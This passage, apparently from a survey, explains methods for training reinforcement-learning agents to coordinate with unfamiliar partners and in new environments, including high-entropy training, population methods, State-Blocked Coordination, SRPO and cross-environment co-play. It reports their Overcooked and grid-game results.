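Developers can then repeat the process with π₁ in place of π₀. An agent at this second level assumes that its partner acts sensibly, so if the partner passes up a move that looked good, the agent infers that the partner knows a reason against it. Every run adds such inferences in the same order, so agents from different runs remain compatible. The method assumes that players take turns and that all designers use the same π₀ and number of levels.

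### High-entropy training

High-entropy training adds a large bonus for randomness to an ordinary algorithm. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, explain its effect with a one-move game in which both players receive the same payoff:

| | Player 2 plays 1 | Player 2 plays 2 | Player 2 plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
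| **Player 1 plays 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Player 1 plays 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play pairs settle on action 1 or action 2 and earn 2, but players from pairs that chose differently lose 2 when they play together. A large bonus keeps both players close to random during training. With a random partner, actions 1 and 2 each earn (2 − 2 + 1)/3 = 1/3 on average, while action 3 earns 1, so both players learn to favour action 3 slightly. After training, they always take their most probable action, which is action 3, so any two players trained this way earn 1.

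In general, the training objective has several peaks, one for each convention, while entropy has a single peak where all actions are equally likely. With enough weight on entropy, only one peak remains. The entropy bonus must reward randomness only in the current decision. If agents also seek out situations that allow more randomness later, they may adopt an arbitrary convention to reach those situations. The proof assumes that training follows the exact gradient of the return. An earlier version also covered training with noisy estimates, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part and now present it as a conjecture.

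The method needs no list of symmetries and takes much less computation than off-belief learning. One run for two-player Hanabi took over 40 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with over 240 for six levels of off-belief learning. In some Overcooked kitchens, cross-play scores kept improving up to a bonus coefficient of 0.50. The highest coefficient the researchers knew of in earlier Overcooked studies was 0.1.

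High entropy fails when good play requires a reliable partner. Suppose Alice loses 8 points by showing Bob the animal. She would still earn 10 − 8 = 2 points if he guessed correctly, but he is now too random to rely on, so she ends the game for 1 point. With a smaller entropy bonus, they invent a code. In Yokai, another cooperative game, agents from separate runs agreed only when the bonus was so large that they could hardly learn anything.

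Ideal versions of these methods would get the following average cross-play scores. For off-belief learning, the two lever players move in turn without seeing each other's choice.

| Method | Lever game | Cat or dog, showing costs 3 | Cat or dog, showing costs 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Other-play | 0.9 | 7 | 2 |
| Off-belief learning | 0.11 | 7 | 2 |
| High entropy | 0.11 | 7 | 1 |

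Off-belief learning and high entropy do badly in the lever game because each player assumes the other chooses at random. Each of the other nine levers then looks slightly better than the 0.9 lever, and the players have no way to coordinate on one of the nine.

### Populations of partners

Population methods leave conventions alone and try to include many of them in training. In fictitious co-play, developers train several self-play pairs with different random seeds and save copies from the start, middle and end of each run, as *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes. They freeze these copies and train a new agent π to maximise its average return with all K of them:

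(1/K) · Σ J(π, πₖ).

The different seeds are meant to supply different conventions, and the early copies stand in for unskilled partners.

This procedure does not ensure that different seeds produce different conventions. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) found that fictitious co-play gained nothing when the population grew from 24 to 36 partners. In an Overcooked example from *PopGen*, nearly all the self-play partners specialised in fetching onions. The agents trained with them never had to put an onion in the pot, and never did so with new partners either.

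Other methods therefore reward variety directly. Maximum-entropy population training adds a bonus for the entropy of the population's average policy. If one partner always goes left and another always goes right, their average policy is a 50:50 mixture, which has the highest possible entropy. But two partners that each choose at random have the same average policy, so the bonus can also produce partners that just act randomly. The method also picks difficult partners more often when it trains the final agent. CoMeDi instead adds partners that score badly with the existing ones, which encourages incompatible conventions.

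Learned generators produce new partners on demand. GAMMA trains a network to compress the behaviour of many partners into a short list of numbers, then samples new lists to create new partners. According to *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), E3T creates partners without a population by mixing the agent's own policy with a random one, while the agent learns to predict their actions.

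### State-Blocked Coordination

State-Blocked Coordination is a 2026 method that gives partners different habits by penalising them for entering certain states. If a cook loses points for walking past the top counter, it has to find another route and may divide the work differently. Kang, Lee and colleagues, in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, define the partner's reward as

R̃ = R − α · [1 if the next state is blocked, otherwise 0],

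where R is the ordinary reward and α the size of the penalty. In practice, they use a smoother penalty that grows as the partner gets closer to a blocked state.

The method trains two policies side by side:

1. The algorithm picks one or more states to block from those that the agents have already visited.
2. A partner policy receives the list of blocked states and practises with copies of itself under the penalised reward. Since the list is part of its input, a single network can learn many habits.
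3. The main agent trains with the ordinary reward. Its partners are copies of itself or this partner policy, with equal probability, and it never learns which states are blocked.
4. The algorithm estimates how much blocking each state costs, and returns to step 1.

Step 4 is needed because some states are essential to the task. For example, a cook who is not allowed to approach the onions cannot make soup, and an agent learns little from training with such a partner. If ΔV is the drop in expected return from blocking a state, the algorithm picks that state with a probability proportional to exp(−β · ΔV). β rises from 0 to 1 during training, so all states are equally likely to be picked at first. By the end, a state with ΔV = 3 is only about 5% as likely to be picked as one with ΔV = 0.

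Kang and colleagues tested the method on a task in which four agents start in the centre of a 5 × 5 grid and must each reach a different one of four destinations. They trained every method with ten random seeds.

| Training method | With its own team | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 990 | 77 |
| Fictitious co-play | 987 | 236 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 960 | 128 |
| GAMMA | 943 | 146 |
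| E3T | 990 | 131 |
| State-Blocked Coordination | 982 | 957 |

There are 4! = 24 ways to assign the destinations. Even if every self-play run picked one of them at random, 24 runs would on average cover only 64% of them. Blocking a destination forces partners to try another assignment, so the main agent meets many more of the 24 assignments. Every agent can see the whole grid, so the main agent can also learn to watch the others and take whichever destination is left.

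The differences are smaller in Overcooked. The table gives the score with the agent's own team and then the cross-play score.

| Training method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 158 / 32 | 287 / 41 | 253 / 187 | 200 / 10 |
| Fictitious co-play | 103 / 107 | 159 / 166 | 224 / 227 | 128 / 140 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 87 / 83 | 142 / 143 | 203 / 205 | 38 / 43 |
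| GAMMA | 66 / 74 | 143 / 142 | 181 / 182 | 108 / 129 |
| E3T | 121 / 38 | 181 / 98 | 234 / 165 | 176 / 105 |
| State-Blocked Coordination | 246 / 168 | 333 / 316 | 257 / 256 | 193 / 160 |

Fictitious co-play and the maximum-entropy population score almost the same with their own team as with other partners, but this is partly because they score lower than other methods with their own team. In Forced Coordination, the maximum-entropy agents score about 40 with any partner, so their gap is only 5 points. State-Blocked Coordination has a gap of 78 points in Counter Circuit, yet it scores highest there with either kind of partner.

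In Counter Circuit, removing the partners that avoid blocked states cut the method's cross-play score from 168 to 38, close to that of self-play. Choosing the blocked states at random, regardless of their cost, reduced the score to 119. Blocking one state at a time usually worked best.

The comparison probably favours the new method somewhat, because the researchers tuned its settings for each environment but ran the other methods from their official code. Baseline scores also vary between studies. In Forced Coordination, the self-play agents trained by Gessler and colleagues scored 138 in cross-play, compared with 10 in this comparison. Partners that avoid blocked states also lead the main agent into unfamiliar situations, and practice in those situations can raise cross-play scores by itself. Some of the improvement in Overcooked may therefore have little to do with conventions.

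However, the results did extend to human partners. Forty participants played 60-second games without knowing which kind of agent they were playing with. State-Blocked Coordination scored highest in all five kitchens, had the fewest collisions per delivery, and received the best ratings for how smoothly the work went.

### Strategic risk aversion

An agent can also fail with new partners because it has learned to leave the work to others. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) call this free-riding and argue that it explains many cross-play failures. It can arise whenever agents share a reward but each is penalised for its own effort.

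In one version of Overcooked, the team earns 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot, while each agent loses 0.2 for every move and 2 for a collision. In all 30 runs with ordinary independent learning, one cook did the work and the other avoided moving. When agents from different runs were paired in cross-play, the results formed a checkerboard pattern. A worker from one run did well with a free-rider from another, but two free-riders together earned little. This differs from a clash of conventions because the agents have no conflicting signals or routes.

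Their remedy trains each agent for the worst partner it could plausibly have. If q is the partner's actual policy, the agent maximises

min over p of [ U(π, p) + KL(p ‖ q) / τ ],

where U(π, p) is its expected return with an imagined partner p. The KL term measures how far p departs from q, and τ sets the agent's caution. Near τ = 0, only the actual partner counts. As τ grows, the agent prepares for larger departures.

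For example, suppose both agents earn 1 point if at least one of them does a job, and each agent that does it loses 0.4 points. If the partner does the job 90% of the time, an agent earns 0.9 on average by doing nothing and 0.6 by working, so ordinary training teaches it to do nothing. With τ = 5, the worst plausible partner works only 6% of the time. The adjusted value of doing nothing drops to 0.45, while working is still worth 0.6 whatever the partner does, so a cautious agent works.

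Qu and colleagues prove two results for simplified games. In two-player symmetric games, the players' costs differ by at most δ in every equilibrium once the level of caution, τ, exceeds C/δ², where C depends on the game and on how random the players are. Halving the permitted difference can therefore require four times as much caution. In a second class of games, caution always raises the shared reward. For example, two robots push an object towards a target, and each is penalised for its own effort. Without caution, they move the object only two thirds of the way. More caution brings it closer, although the extra effort eventually lowers each robot's own payoff.

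The practical algorithm, SRPO, trains every agent with an adversary in place of its partner and penalises the adversary for departing from the partner's actual behaviour. In the modified Overcooked, it removed free-riding and raised scores both in training and in cross-play. In a game where two chasers must catch a runner, SRPO agents did slightly worse in training, but their performance fell much less with a new partner or runner. In the RWARE warehouse, the researchers trained teams of four robots and tested teams of ten. Collisions sharply reduced the deliveries of ordinary teams, while SRPO teams delivered more. When pairs of language models debated school mathematics problems, SRPO raised the share of problems that both models got right in all six pairings, by 2 to 14 percentage points.

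These tests mainly compared SRPO with ordinary independent learning. In the researchers' version of Overcooked, fictitious co-play also did much worse than SRPO, despite using more computation. They found that a bonus for randomness alone did not reliably prevent free-riding. Caution alone does not remove conventions either. In the lever game, a cautious player should still pull the lever that its partner usually pulls, even though the partner might pull a different one by mistake.

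### When varied partners add little

Training with many partners is a waste if they barely affect the agent's return. Chen and colleagues tested whether their Level of Influence, which measures how much an agent's rewards depend on who its co-player is, can predict when this is the case. They used four two-player Melting Pot games with four maps each. On every map, they trained agents by self-play and in populations of three and five that learned together, then tested them with four saved versions of a separate self-play agent.

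Larger populations of training partners usually helped, but by very different amounts. On one map of the prisoner's dilemma, the average reward rose from 64.6 with self-play to 83.5 with a population of five. On a map of Chicken, a game in which both players lose out if neither gives way, it rose only from 60.4 to 60.6. That map had the lowest Level of Influence of the four Chicken maps.

Within each game, the correlation between the Level of Influence and the improvement was between 0.86 and 0.99. Each correlation is based on only four maps, and a correlation of at least 0.86 in either direction would arise by chance about 14% of the time. But chance is a less likely explanation because all four games showed the same pattern. The numbers can't be compared between games because they depend on how each game's rewards work.

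The researchers then used the measure to divide 120 million training steps among the four maps of each game. They used only self-play on maps with a low Level of Influence, and used the steps saved to train a larger population on the map where it was highest. Average rewards were significantly higher than with an equal division in three of the four games. However, measuring the Level of Influence took another 30 million steps, which were not added to the training under the equal division. An estimate that took only 10 million steps led to similar results.

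LeRoy and Kolb also found no clear benefit in their game of drones and observers. They trained some agents with teammates that used three different learning algorithms, which took three times as many steps. With a teammate trained by a fourth algorithm, these agents averaged 175 points, compared with 129 for the independent learners. Scores varied too much to tell whether the improvement was real.

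### Can a population cover real partners?

The main objection to population methods is that nobody knows how to build a population that covers the partners an agent will meet. According to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), much of this work aims to cover the behaviour of unfamiliar people. But developers can only measure how much their simulated partners differ from each other, not how well they cover that behaviour. For example, two cooks who carry the same onions by different routes count as varied by many measures, even though an agent needs the same skills to help either one.

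*PopGen* defines variety in the terms people would use. A language model describes different ways to play, such as a cook who only carries onions to the pot, and turns each description into a program. Agents trained with these programs as partners had the highest average scores with new partners in all four tasks tested, although in two tasks the lead over CoMeDi was within the variation between runs. With their worst partner in Overcooked, they averaged 31 points, compared with 11 for CoMeDi, 2 for the maximum-entropy population and 0 for fictitious co-play. Their scores had a standard deviation of 45, so some runs still failed almost completely.

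A few well-chosen partners may be enough. *PopGen* trained agents with between one and eight distinct programs as partners. Agents trained with one or two always failed completely with at least one new partner. The worst scores improved markedly from three programs onwards, and average scores levelled off after four. But the new partners were also short programs with easily described habits, so they resembled the training partners more than people would.

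Strategic risk aversion doesn't require a population of partners, because the agent prepares for anyone who behaves roughly like its training partner. This protects it from lazy or careless partners, but not necessarily from partners with different habits. Other-play, off-belief learning and high-entropy training don't require a population either. They are better suited to robots from several companies that have agreed on a training method than to human partners, who have made no such agreement.

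Only tests with people can show whether a population covers human partners, but researchers increasingly use programs trained to imitate people instead, according to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026). These programs may not adapt to their partners as people would. The 40 people who played with State-Blocked Coordination agents could adapt, though they had only 60 seconds to do so.

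## Does training in many environments help, and does it help with new partners too?

State-Blocked Coordination and similar methods vary an agent's partners but usually train it in only one kitchen or on one map. The agent can learn to work with new partners there and still fail in a different kitchen or on a different map. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested agents trained with two partner methods, fictitious co-play and E3T, in 100 new, generated Overcooked kitchens, and agents from both methods scored zero in all of them.

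Training in many kitchens is the obvious way to prepare an agent for new ones. In CoinRun, training single agents on more levels closed the gap between training and test performance, and Schäfer's warehouse robots coped better with new shelf heights after domain randomisation. It is less obvious that training in many kitchens should also prepare an agent for new partners.

### From one level to 10,000

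McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, measured the effect of more training levels in four games whose levels a program can generate:

- In HarvestPatch, six players collect apples for 1 point each. Apples grow back more slowly the fewer are left in their patch, and an empty patch never recovers.
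- In Traffic Navigation, eight players cross a map full of obstacles. Each earns a point for reaching its goal and loses one for a collision.
- In this version of Overcooked, two cooks make tomato soup and see only the 7 × 7 squares around them.
- In Capture the Flag, two teams of two try to steal each other's flag and carry it home.

The researchers trained agents by self-play on between 1 and 10,000 levels, with nine or ten runs for each number of levels. They tested every agent on 100 held-out levels from the same generator. The table gives the average score on the training levels and then on the held-out ones.

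| Training levels | HarvestPatch | Traffic Navigation | Overcooked | Capture the Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 / 97 | 66 / 6 | 360 / 0.4 | 214 / 3 |
| 10 | 115 / 101 | 59 / 28 | 346 / 3 | 222 / 45 |
| 100 | 114 / 110 | 60 / 51 | 352 / 103 | 174 / 129 |
| 1,000 | 114 / 110 | 59 / 59 | 297 / 245 | 159 / 148 |
| 10,000 | 115 / 113 | 59 / 59 | 284 / 274 | 162 / 151 |

Scores on held-out levels rose in every game as the number of training levels increased, and in three games the generalisation gap was close to zero at about 1,000 levels. In Overcooked, agents trained in ten kitchens delivered almost nothing in a new one, and the gap was still 52 points at 1,000 levels and 10 points at 10,000.

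Scores on the training levels tended to fall as the number of levels grew. Part of this is luck, because an agent with a single training level may get an unusually easy or hard one. But luck can hardly explain the drop in Overcooked from 352 points with 100 kitchens to 284 with 10,000, since sets of that size should be about equally difficult on average. All the agents in a game had the same network and the same number of training steps, so those with 10,000 kitchens had far less practice in each.

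In Capture the Flag, McKee and colleagues also had the agents play against each other and calculated Elo ratings. One level was in every training set, so they could compare all the agents on a level they had trained on.

| Training levels | Rating on the shared training level | Rating on held-out levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | 1245 | 1248 |
| 1,000 | 1142 | 1349 |
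| 10,000 | 1124 | 1369 |

On held-out levels, more training levels always led to a higher rating. On the shared level, the rating peaked at 1245 with 100 training levels and fell to 1124 with 10,000, so agents trained on 100 levels should beat those trained on 10,000 about two thirds of the time there. Yet agents trained only on the shared level were by far the worst at it. Beginners have few chances to stumble on a reward in a single large map, whereas a varied set includes easier maps where they can first learn to navigate.

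### Mixed groups

McKee and colleagues then had agents with more and less varied training play together. On held-out levels of Traffic Navigation and Overcooked, an agent earned more reward if it had trained on many levels, and also if its co-players had.

The result was different in HarvestPatch, where one agent joined five others that had trained on a different number of levels. Individual rewards were highest for agents that had trained on one level and joined a group trained on 10,000, and lowest for agents that had trained on 10,000 levels and joined a group trained on one. This was true on both the training level and held-out levels.

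The game's rules may explain why. If a patch has three or more apples left, each missing apple grows back with a probability of 2.5% per step. The probability falls to 0.5% with two apples left and 0.1% with one. Everyone benefits when players leave some apples alone, but a player who takes the last ones gets the points immediately. Agents with varied training may have learned more restraint, which a greedy newcomer could exploit. The researchers did not test this explanation. In any case, the newcomer's high reward mostly reflects whom it played with, so it is poor evidence that training on one level generalises well.

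### More co-players on one level

In a separate experiment, McKee and colleagues trained agents on a single level and varied how many learned together, from one to eight (or 16 in Capture the Flag). They measured how much the agents in a population differed by estimating the probability that two of them would choose different actions in the same situation, which they call expected action variation. They then tested agents on the training level together with agents from other populations.

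| Game | Action variation among eight agents | Score after self-play | Score after training in a group of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | 0.49 | 192 | 184 |
| Traffic Navigation | 0.18 | 57 | 59 |
| Overcooked | 0.54 | 200 | 303 |
| Capture the Flag (Elo rating) | 0.44 | 751 | 1123 |

Larger populations helped in Overcooked and Capture the Flag but made no significant difference in the other two games. Going from one agent to two brought the largest single improvement, raising the score to 264 points in Overcooked and the rating to 936 in Capture the Flag. Action variation did not predict which games would benefit, since agents' actions differed almost as much in HarvestPatch as in Overcooked. Two agents can choose different actions and still present a co-player with much the same problem, for example if they pick the same apples in a different order.

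Training eight agents also takes eight times as many steps as training one, while training on 10,000 levels takes no more steps than training on one. The researchers combined the two kinds of variety only in HarvestPatch, where they measured how differently the agents behaved but not how well they scored, so the study cannot show whether an agent needs both.

### More tasks or more data?

Training on more levels usually increases both the variety and the amount of data. Hidaoui and colleagues separated the two in September 2026, in the experiments that accompany their theorem on task coverage. Their agents learned offline, from recordings of other agents, without acting in the environment. The recordings came from 28 tasks in four environments: the RWARE warehouse, a set of StarCraft-style battles called SMAX, a foraging game, and Connector, in which agents link pairs of points on a grid.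 Another 34 tasks, used only for testing, differed from the training tasks in features such as the number of agents, the size of the map or the number of shelves.

A single network chose the whole team's actions one agent at a time, taking into account the actions it had already chosen. To handle teams of different sizes, the researchers filled the places of absent agents with zeros and shuffled the order of the agents. Each training batch contained equal amounts of data from every task. The network never received a task's name, so it had to infer the task from its observations.

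Networks that learned from many tasks scored much higher on the test tasks than networks that learned from one, with each of three training methods. The best results were on average 5.4 times as high in RWARE, 3.2 times in SMAX, 2.9 times in Connector and 1.3 times in the foraging game, for an overall average of 3.2. Such ratios can make an improvement look larger than it is. For example, if a score rises from 5% to 27% of that of a team trained directly on the task, it is 5.4 times as high but still poor.

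In RWARE, the researchers also added more data from the same tasks. Scores rose on the training tasks but soon levelled off on the test tasks. To improve further on the test tasks, the policy needed recordings from other warehouses, as Schäfer's results with shelf heights also suggested.

As they added RWARE tasks, scores on the training tasks fell, much as happened with McKee and colleagues' cooks. Increasing the network's size from 116,000 to 6.2 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) reversed some of this loss and raised scores on the test tasks too. Earlier work with one of the three methods had found that the smallest of these networks was best for a single task. Covering many tasks apparently takes a larger network, so part of the drop in scores may have come from using networks that were too small.

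In the foraging game, one of the three methods got worse as tasks were added, possibly because nearly all the recordings showed expert play. All the results rely on a central controller, so the agents never had to coordinate with a teammate that followed another policy.

### Choosing levels automatically

Many randomly generated levels are too easy or impossible, so an agent learns little from them. Unsupervised environment design methods are meant to find levels from which the agent can still learn. Like MADRID, they usually search for levels with high estimated regret, where the agent seems to fall well short of the best possible policy.

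With several agents, regret depends on the co-player as well as the level. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, illustrate this with a table of one agent's regret on four levels against three opponents:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent A** | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| **Opponent B** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
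| **Opponent C** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| **Average** | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A method that chooses the level and the opponent separately picks level 3 and opponent C, which have the highest average regret. The agent's regret for that pair is 0.4. Its regret is highest, at 0.6, on level 1 against opponent A, but the averages don't show this. In a real game, an opponent that charges may be most dangerous on an open map, and a defensive one in a maze.

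MAESTRO therefore searches for pairs:

1. It keeps frozen copies of the agent from earlier in training as opponents. Each opponent has its own store of levels on which the agent has done badly against it.
2. It picks an opponent, usually the one whose store contains the level with the highest regret. Every opponent keeps a minimum probability of selection.
3. With a fixed probability, it takes a level from that opponent's store, and the agent trains on it.
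4. Otherwise, it generates a new random level, and the agent plays there without learning from the result.
5. It estimates the agent's regret and updates the store, which holds only the levels with the highest regret.
6. From time to time it freezes a new copy of the agent, adds it to the opponents, and continues from step 2.

Because the opponents are frozen, a level's regret score does not become outdated when an opponent changes, though it does when the agent improves.

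Samvelyan and colleagues trained MAESTRO agents on generated levels of a laser tag game and a two-car race, then tested them against unfamiliar opponents on 13 human-designed laser tag maps and 21 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. Overall, the MAESTRO agents did better than agents from six combinations of older methods, which chose levels and opponents separately. As in Capture the Flag, agents trained on varied levels also beat specialists trained only on the test map, here with the same number of updates and in a comparison on four laser tag maps and three tracks.

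In laser tag, MAESTRO gradually picked maps with more walls. The maps first grew larger, then shrank once the opponents became skilled, since small maps lead to more encounters. If training reaches an equilibrium, theory guarantees that the agent plays optimally against the hardest mixture of levels and opponents. This guarantee and both test games are limited to two players with opposed interests.

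### The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge

Cooperative games have been harder for automatic level generation. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024), in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, built a benchmark in which agents train in generated kitchens and are then tested in kitchens that the generator did not produce, with familiar and new partners. A designer, which may be a random program or a neural network, puts one object after another on an empty grid: walls, cooks, serving points, onions, pots and bowls. The researchers compared four ways of choosing kitchens:

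- Domain randomisation places the objects at random and uses every kitchen once.
- Prioritised level replay (PLR) also starts from random kitchens, but stores those with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly.
- ACCEL makes small changes to stored kitchens, such as moving a pot or replacing a wall with floor, and keeps the changed versions that have high regret.
- PAIRED trains a designer network. It rewards the designer for kitchens in which a second team of agents does better than the team in training. An impossible kitchen earns the designer nothing, because both teams score zero.

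The table gives the average score of agents playing with copies of themselves. A soup is worth 20 points.

| Training kitchens | Five original kitchens | 32 other test kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 4.2 | 13.1 |
| PLR | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ACCEL | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| PAIRED | 13.1 | 19.9 |
| The five original kitchens | 216.8 | not reported |

Even with PAIRED, the agents averaged less than one soup per episode in the original kitchens. The last row shows that the network could learn all five, so the low scores were due to the training kitchens. Many of the 32 other kitchens were rotated, mirrored or narrower versions of a simple square room. The scores varied widely between these versions, although a cook who understood the task could use the same strategy in all of them.

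McKee and colleagues' agents reached 274 points in new kitchens after training on random ones, so training on random kitchens can work. Their generator discarded kitchens in which nobody could make soup. Ruhdorfer and colleagues followed the usual practice in this field and kept such kitchens, which made up about a quarter of their random ones. They also trained their agents for about 400 million steps, compared with 3 billion for McKee and colleagues. McKee and colleagues took their test kitchens from the training generator, while Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested on the five original kitchens, which contain narrow passages and dividing walls that a random generator rarely produces in a useful arrangement.

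The PAIRED agents often did only slightly better than an agent that moved at random when their partners came from populations trained in the original kitchens. This is weak evidence of how well they adapt to partners, because an agent that can hardly make soup in a kitchen with a copy of itself will not do much better there with an unfamiliar partner.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues left out MAESTRO because its way of choosing opponents does not carry over easily to cooperation. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) used MAESTRO in Overcooked as a baseline for a new method, with 6,000 generated kitchens of 7 × 5 squares.

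### Can new kitchens stand in for new partners?

Jha and colleagues proposed a simpler approach, cross-environment cooperation. An agent trains only with copies of itself, but in a different environment in every episode. If m is an environment drawn from the set M, it maximises

E[ U(π, π, m) ], with m drawn from M,

where U(π, π, m) is the team's expected return when both players follow π. There are no other partners in this objective, so one would expect the agent to settle on private conventions, as self-play agents usually do.

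The researchers first tried it in a small game. Two agents start on opposite sides of a 5 × 5 grid, and both earn 3 points per step while they stand on different green squares. Every step costs 1 point. On the standard map, both green squares are equally far from each agent, so a pair can only settle by convention who goes where. Self-play agents from separate runs often chose the same square. Agents trained with random starting positions and random green squares scored 0.93 in cross-play on the standard map, although it had been kept out of their training. The maximum of the scale is 1, and perfect play would score 0.955, because it takes three steps to reach the squares:

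(97 × 2 − 3 × 1) / 200 = 0.955.

On most random maps, one of the green squares is closer to one agent than to the other. A rule such as "take the square that is closer to you than to your partner" works without prior agreement, and training favours it in every run. On the standard map the distances are tied, but an agent can watch where its partner goes and take the other square. Memory seems to matter here, since networks without it never learned to earn a positive score.

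Jha and colleagues made the game harder by adding a second pair of squares, in pink, that earned the same reward, so there were four ways to succeed instead of two. Cross-environment agents still did best in cross-play on the standard map, scoring 0.40 compared with 0.25 for fictitious co-play and 0.08 for self-play, but they scored lower than in the original game. The agents may have gone back to relying on conventions, or they may have found the larger game harder to learn.

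For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. It keeps only the walls of one of the five original kitchens, then places a pot, onions, plates and a serving point where the cooks can reach them. It then adds a second set of objects, sometimes rotates the room, and discards any kitchen that matches a test kitchen. All the agents trained for 3 billion steps. In cross-play in the five original kitchens, the cross-environment agents beat agents trained with self-play, fictitious co-play and E3T, even though the other agents had trained in the test kitchens.

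Eighty people then played with the agents in Counter Circuit or the Coordination Ring, 40 in each. Cross-environment agents scored higher with them than fictitious co-play agents but lower than E3T agents, which had trained in these two kitchens. But people rated the cross-environment agents as more adaptable and less frustrating, and collided with them least often. Getting out of a person's way can take time, which may explain why the agents people preferred did not score highest.

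These results may depend on how similar the training and test kitchens are, since they share the same walls. Ruhdorfer and colleagues retrained the cross-environment agents and tested them in the 32 other kitchens of their benchmark. The agents averaged 0.46 points there, while agents trained in purely random kitchens scored 13.1. The researchers call this analysis preliminary, but it suggests that even 10¹⁷ kitchens can be too similar if they come from only five floor plans.

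The cross-play scores may also overstate how well the agents have learned to work with new partners. Gessler and colleagues found that agents in the original Overcooked fail with strangers largely because they end up in unfamiliar states. Training with random kitchens and starting positions exposes agents to many new states, so it can raise cross-play scores even if the agents learn nothing about resolving conflicting conventions.

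### Varying both

A task in which the agents must agree separates these two explanations. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, published in November 2026, used a foraging game on a grid with two goals, where both agents have to reach the same goal and stay there. The researchers varied the goal locations during training and held out some locations and some partners for testing.

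All methods did well with familiar goal locations and partners. Self-play and fictitious co-play failed when the goals moved. Agents trained by cross-environment cooperation coped with the new locations but did worse with new partners. When both the locations and partners were new, these agents earned about half as much reward as agents trained with the study's method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), which varies both during training.

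Moving the goals rules out a convention such as "meet in the top left corner", because there may be no goal there. Agents can still learn "meet at the goal further to the left", which works on almost every map and is just as arbitrary, since another training run can learn to go right. In the game with the green squares, by contrast, a good general rule could settle most maps without an arbitrary choice. Whether varied environments remove conventions therefore depends on whether they give the agents a shared reason to prefer one solution.

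The researchers found arbitrary choices in Overcooked too, among agents that had trained by self-play in many kitchens. In one corner of the Coordination Ring, some of these agents set off clockwise with their onion and others anticlockwise. CECP makes use of such differences in two stages:

1. Several partners train separately, each by self-play in a stream of generated kitchens. For Overcooked, the researchers trained six and, as in fictitious co-play, saved each of them early, midway and late in training.
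2. The partners stop learning. A new agent then trains with a partner drawn from this collection in a newly generated kitchen, and maximises its average return over both.

Jha and colleagues had already tried combining varied partners with varied environments, by adding E3T's partly random partners to cross-environment training. Cross-play scores in the original kitchens fell from 131 to 28. Midway through training, the combined version earned only about half as much as the version without these partners, and the researchers suspected it needed a larger network and more training time.

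CECP gives the agent an additional task to make this learning easier. A recurrent network condenses everything the agent has observed so far into a list of numbers, z. One part of the network uses z to choose an action, and another uses z and that action to predict the next state. Training maximises

return − λ · L, with L = E[ −log p(next state | z, own action) ],

where λ sets the weight of the prediction task. The loss L is small when the network gives a high probability to what actually happens next. Since the next state also depends on what the partner does, the network can predict it well only if z contains information about the partner.

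Without the prediction task, cross-play scores were clearly lower. The trained network predicted the movements of both people and other agents better than chance. The researchers could also tell from z how far a partner had got in its training, more accurately as an episode went on. The agents used this information. In one situation, an agent holding an onion could add it to a nearby pot that contained one onion or to another pot that contained two. With a skilled partner, it tended to choose the nearby pot and leave the last onion to its partner. With a beginner, it preferred to fill the other pot so that at least one soup would start cooking.

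Finally, 73 people played in Counter Circuit or the Coordination Ring with agents trained by six methods, for one game of 200 steps each. CECP agents scored significantly higher with them than the other five kinds of agent, four of which had trained in the test kitchens. People also rated the CECP agents as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way.

The six methods did not include E3T, which had beaten cross-environment cooperation in the earlier test with people, so nobody has compared E3T directly with CECP. CECP also differs from cross-environment cooperation in both its partners and its prediction task, and the test with people does not show how much each contributed. By the researchers' measure, CECP's partners differed from one another about as much as those in fictitious co-play and less than those in CoMeDi. All the kitchens came from Jha and colleagues'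 generator, so CECP may have the same trouble with unfamiliar floor plans.

### What broad training costs

Generating kitchens takes little computation. Jha and colleagues' program runs up to 10 million steps per minute on one graphics processor, so 3 billion steps can take as little as five hours. Training CECP takes 3 billion steps for each of six partners and another 3 billion for the final agent, seven times as many as cross-environment cooperation. The researchers report that each stage took about a day on a cluster of processors.

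Whether this is a lot of training depends on how many kitchens the agent will work in. Suppose a population method also needs six partners and one final agent, but has to train them again for every kitchen. Both methods then need seven training runs for one kitchen. For 100 kitchens, the population method needs 700, while CECP still needs seven, provided that the generator produces kitchens similar enough to the real ones.

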